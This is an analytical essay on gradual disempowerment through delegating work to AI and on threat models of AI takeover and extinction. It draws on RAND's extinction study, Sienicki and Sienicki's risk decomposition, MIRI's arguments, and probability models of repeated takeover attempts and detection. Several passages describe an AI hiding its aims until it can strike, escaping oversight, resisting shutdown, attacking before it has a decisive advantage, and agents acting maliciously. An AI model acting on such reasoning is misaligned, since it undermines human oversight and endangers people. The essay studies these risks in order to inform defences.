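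These checks are good at finding common mistakes but can miss rare ones. If the AI makes a dangerous error in one request per thousand, the chance that none appears in the first 1,250 requests is 0.999¹²⁵⁰, or about 29 percent. Even if one appeared, the AI could still meet both targets, although the doctor who noticed it might stop the trial.

Even when an AI trial is planned in careful stages, people may disagree about whether to start it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about a trial of the renewal service Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) is dated the next day. By October, the state had added three more AI trials, including Nolla's.

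Delegation has gone much faster inside AI companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude was already writing more than 90 percent of the company's codebase in September. According to OpenAI's November figures, its agents complete nearly half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These figures measure how much work the companies delegate, not how much authority. People still set the research priorities at OpenAI.

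The contrast partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since people delegate slowly where a mistake could injure a patient and quickly where a programmer can undo it. But the work that AI companies are quickly delegating includes building the next AI. If that AI turned out to be dangerous, the harm could spread far beyond the company, and no licensing board checks the changes to its code.

### The November 2026 dispute

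Leaders of AI companies argued in public that autumn about how much people should delegate to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. People who hold this view compare it with self-driving cars. Once the evidence shows that the cars are safer than human drivers, they say, people should drive much less.

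Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic answered that Amodei had often called for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

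Rivals took the opposite position without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied on the day the report came out. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it.

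Amodei said that the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favours much more of the second, but would slow down or stop if automation threatened severe job losses, or if AI was building new AI without enough human supervision. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products as everyone else.

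OpenAI's plans give that accusation some support. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes a post in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reject complete automation but expect AI to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, working with human researchers. Their position and Amodei's seem closer than the argument in November suggested.

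Amodei's distinction between completing tasks and governing is useful for deciding what to forbid, but gradual disempowerment could happen entirely through tasks. The freight company's AI, for example, never governed anybody. If an AI assessed every disability benefit claim in a country, some people would say it was completing a task, while a claimant it had turned down might say it was governing. The right description would depend on whether a person could overrule the AI and knew enough to do so.

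### When control is hard to take back

Withdrawing an AI becomes much harder once nobody else can do its job. Utah could end its acne trial with little trouble because the patients would go back to doctors, who are still treating acne elsewhere.

Suppose a ministry employs 1,000 officers, each of whom decides 1,000 benefit claims a year. It gives the work to an AI and stops hiring. It doesn't dismiss anyone, but 15 percent of the remaining officers leave each year, so 1,000 × 0.85^t are left after t years, or 197 after ten years.

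The ministry then discovers that the AI has been rejecting valid claims and wants its officers to take over. If each officer can train two recruits a year, the workforce triples annually. The time needed to get back to 1,000 officers is

log₃(1,000/197) ≈ 1.5 years

Each year of delegation therefore adds about eight weeks to the recovery. Claims keep arriving at a rate of a million a year. If the ministry switched the AI off at once, about 750,000 claims would go undecided during the recovery, even if training took no time away from casework, so ministers might well leave the faulty AI running while they recruited.

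The example is optimistic in several ways. It assumes that officers who have not decided a claim for ten years still remember how. If the AI's speed had led the government to offer more benefits and the number of claims had tripled, the recovery would take another year. Once the last experienced officer left, nobody could train the recruits, and the ministry would have to work out the job again from written rules or ask the AI to train them.

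The ministry also has to find out that something is wrong. If the AI reports on its own performance and no officer checks claims independently, the ministry may never learn that the AI rejected valid claims. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears such ignorance more than killer robots. He imagines a world in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science because the systems that run them have become too complicated.

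A private firm would have the same problems and would also have competitors. A freight company that went back to human planners would have higher costs than its rivals until it had rebuilt its staff, and perhaps afterwards. If a law required every freight company to change back at the same time, none would be at a disadvantage to the others, but all their customers would face the disruption at once.

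The ministry could protect itself by permanently keeping 300 officers at work on real claims. It could then return to full strength in about 1.1 years, however long the AI had been in use, and the officers' decisions would provide a check on the AI's. But the treasury would be paying 300 salaries for work that the AI could do more cheaply, and after ten years without a scandal, those jobs would be an obvious target for cuts.

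## How much power a catastrophe would take

The ministry's AI could do a great deal of harm by rejecting valid claims for years, even though it isn't all-powerful. An AI with hostile aims would not need unlimited power either. Destroying something usually takes less power than ruling it, because a destroyer has to succeed only once.

On September 11, 2001, nineteen hijackers with no government power and no special scientific skill killed nearly 3,000 people. Sotala (2018) points out in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's weapons could start a third world war with no more than human intelligence.

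A group that wants to cause a catastrophe can still fail for lack of ability. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, and it wanted to kill huge numbers of people. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 injured thousands but killed fewer than twenty. An AI might give a similar group the competence that Aum lacked. The AI would not need power of its own, because the group would supply the money, premises and labour.

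An AI acting for itself would have expert knowledge of many fields at once and could run thousands of copies. But it would have to work through people or machines to do things the hijackers and the cult could do themselves, such as board a plane or rent a building. Unlike a suicidal attacker, an AI that wanted anything beyond the attack would also need the power stations to keep running afterwards.

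### Four outcomes

The outcomes people fear differ in how much power they require:

| Outcome | What it requires | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Serious damage, such as a long power cut | One successful attack or one bad mistake | Lasting control of anything |
| Mass death (ten million people or more) | Reaching large populations, or controlling something already very destructive | Surviving the human response |
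| Permanent loss of human control | Preventing or defeating every later attempt to take control back | Killing large numbers of people |
| Extinction | Reaching every group of survivors, however remote | Speed, if the AI is already in control |

The order is only approximate, because an AI could cause extinction without ever ruling the world, for example if it killed everyone and wrecked the power stations it ran on.

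The third outcome is close to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for "complete world domination". How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, notes that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. Domination still requires far less than omnipotence, since a ruler can be much stronger than everyone else without being able to cure ageing or predict the weather.

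Sotala proposes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. An AI that wasn't superintelligent could reach it by being good enough at one dangerous thing, such as cyberwarfare or manipulating people. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences. In its standard case, AI Impacts also allows that minds only slightly better than ours could find highly destructive ideas.

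An AI might also attack before it had a decisive advantage. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of taking over now and would have a 60 percent chance in two years, but a rival AI has a 90 percent chance of taking over before then. If it waits, its chance is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 percent, so it does better by attacking now. It would still fail nine times out of ten, perhaps after killing many people. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several AIs reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

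From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to conquer the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that stop people from exploiting such an advantage would not stop an AI. For instance, most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing it all would hurt more than a second fortune would help. An AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally would accept the bet at a 51 percent chance of winning. Not every AI would value resources this way, but one that did might exploit an advantage that a government would not.

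### RAND's search for a route to extinction

The research organisation RAND studied the last row of the table in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction, because some people would survive it.

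They examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive. People are too widely scattered, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.
- **Disease.** A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team did judge engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.
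- **Changes to the atmosphere.** Faster climate change of the ordinary kind would still leave places to live, if only near the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise their production on an industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after human society had collapsed. Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

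This is only limited reassurance. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, according to the study, an AI could still cause considerable devastation if it had the instructions, the access and the authority to make decisions. RAND would count a nuclear war that left a million survivors as a failure to wipe out humanity, even though it would kill more than 99.9 percent of people.

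The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* and asked why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. The group also argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause human extinction later, by any method and at any speed it liked.

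The second argument is good because it removes the need to reach every remote community at once. But the Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country that could bomb another city the next day, and an AI would need some comparable threat. The occupation also ended after five years, when other countries' armies defeated Germany. To keep control permanently, an AI would have to make sure that nobody was left who could defeat it.

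### What makes a loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki take a broader view than RAND of which outcomes are existential. Their failure-mode analysis traces how a danger might develop and which barriers would have to fail. They count three outcomes as existential: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen even if people were healthy and prosperous.

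In their analysis, misuse, careless organisations and competition between companies can all lead to disaster, and a single action can have lasting effects even if someone switches the AI off the next day. So RAND's four requirements are best read as conditions for an AI to cause extinction by itself.

But Sienicki and Sienicki also demand more evidence than many warnings provide. Someone who shows that an AI could black out a continent still needs separate evidence that the blackout would spread to other systems, that people would fail to contain it, and that survivors could never rebuild. Even fifty years without recovery would not prove that the disaster is permanent, because the society may still recover later.

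They divide the total risk as follows:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that, after a catastrophe, people avoid all three permanent outcomes. The paper gives no numbers, so suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent, Q is 80 percent, and the chance of losing control gradually, with no catastrophe, is 3 percent. The total risk is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.03, or 5 percent. In this example, someone who thought only about sudden disasters would miss more than half of the risk.

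Q can also be misleading by itself. Suppose better security prevents most of the milder catastrophes but none of the worst ones, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 10 to 4 percent. The chance of a catastrophe that leads to permanent loss stays at 2 percent. Q falls from 80 to 50 percent, which looks worse, although the world has become safer.

### Steps that multiply and attempts that add up

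How likely a takeover looks depends on how the obstacles combine. If a takeover needs five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If the AI can instead make ten independent attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

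A sceptic who divides the plan into ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, gets an 11 percent chance that the whole plan works, while a believer who allows fifty attempts gets a 92 percent chance that at least one does. Sotala accepts that takeover stories contain many specific details, each of which makes the story less likely. He responds by looking for alternative routes, since the failure of one story is little evidence against the others.

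Both calculations can go wrong if the chances are linked. In the first, suppose there is an even chance that the AI is so capable that it passes each step 99 percent of the time, and otherwise it passes each one 61 percent of the time. The average is still 80 percent, but the chance of passing all five steps rises to

½ × (0.99⁵ + 0.61⁵) ≈ 52 percent

Repeated attempts help an AI less if their success depends on the same conditions. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that people's defences are so weak that each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, and that otherwise every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 10 percent, compared with about 40 percent if the attempts were independent.

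The second calculation also assumes that a failed attempt costs the AI nothing. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failure leads people to stop the AI for good. After each attempt, the chance that it has failed and the AI is free to try again is r = (1 − p)(1 − d). The chance of success within ten attempts is then

p × (1 − r¹⁰)/(1 − r)

With p at 5 percent, this gives:

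| Chance that a failure gets the AI stopped | Chance of success within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 percent |
| 10 percent | 27 percent |
| 50 percent | 10 percent |
| 100 percent | 5 percent |

Noticing failures and acting on them can therefore cut the danger by a factor of up to eight, even if people get no better at preventing the first attempt. Some defences would help people notice. Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* that if laboratories constantly sequenced the viruses in circulation, it would be hard for a biological weapon to spread around the world unnoticed. People also have to respond, because the AI stays in the top row of the table if nobody acts on the alarm.

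A superintelligence could avoid this by making all its attempts at once, as MIRI suggests. But preparing ten attacks would give people ten chances to discover one. If each has a 10 percent chance of being discovered beforehand, all ten stay secret only 35 percent of the time. If discovering one let people stop them all, the AI's chance of success would fall from 40 to about 14 percent. A superintelligence might be much better at keeping secrets than a 10 percent chance of discovery implies.

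MIRI also points out that stopping one dangerous AI does not stop other companies' projects. People could shut down nine AIs and still lose to a tenth. So d in the formula has to mean the chance that people stop every AI that might try, which would require competing companies and governments to agree.

### The case that people would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would crush humanity in a conflict that "wouldn't even be close". According to *Book Review*, a sympathetic account of the book, the title is meant literally, provided that someone builds the superintelligence under roughly present conditions and with roughly current techniques. The reviewer would add only the word "probably".

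MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one because of its technology, and that a superintelligence would develop new technology much faster than people do. By this reasoning, the AI could rely on simulations to limit the number of physical tests, as the designers of space probes do. It would probably favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, because small things are quicker to build and test.

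MIRI also expects the superintelligence to stay hidden, or make itself indispensable, until it can strike. It could kill everyone without having extinction as a goal, though RAND treats that goal as a requirement. For example, if it covered the planet with fast-growing industry, the heat and waste could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI likens its attitude toward people to a builder's attitude toward the crabgrass on a construction site.

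This argument doesn't require anyone to specify how an AI would win. A spectator can be sure that Stockfish will beat an amateur without predicting a single move. MIRI thinks the stronger player would have an even greater advantage in the real world, which has far more possible moves than chess. Refuting a particular scenario, such as the one with diamond-like machines, therefore doesn't refute the general argument.

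The argument is weaker on how the superintelligence would get so far ahead. The modern army in MIRI's comparison arrives with its weapons already made. An AI would be more like a modern engineer stranded in the eleventh century, who knows how a rifle works but has no steel mill and depends on the locals for food. The engineer might eventually become very powerful, but the locals would have time to notice.

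A commenter on MIRI's statement also objects that its case in effect relies on AI improving extremely fast. If AI went from dangerous to unbeatable in a few weeks, people would have little time to react. If that took several years, weaker AIs would probably try something first and fail, and people could improve their defences, partly with other AIs' help. Readers of the newsletter Understanding AI quote a passage that predicts a competitive economy of many AIs instead of a single ruler. A decisive advantage would be harder to get in such a world because it requires a lead over everybody else, though competition between AIs would not by itself make any of them loyal to people.

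This is the strongest objection because it applies even if a superintelligence would beat the world as it is today. It depends only on the possibility that the world would be better prepared by the time the superintelligence arrived. There is some evidence that people are getting warnings. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the year's International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing a loss of human control. They would first have to become much better at planning for themselves over long periods, hiding their actions, escaping oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some agents had already acted autonomously and maliciously.

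MIRI doubts that warnings would be enough. It argues that the economy will probably depend more on AI over time, so shutting systems down would become more costly just as the evidence of danger became clearer. The incidents of 2026 fit both views so far. People discovered what the agents had done, and OpenAI restricted some of its work in response, but companies kept building more capable models.

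Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a strong case about an AI that is already far ahead and has the means to act. Their case that an AI would reach that position before people stopped it is weaker, because it depends on the speed of progress and on how people respond. Even if they are wrong about that, an AI might try to take over too early and kill millions of people before it lost.
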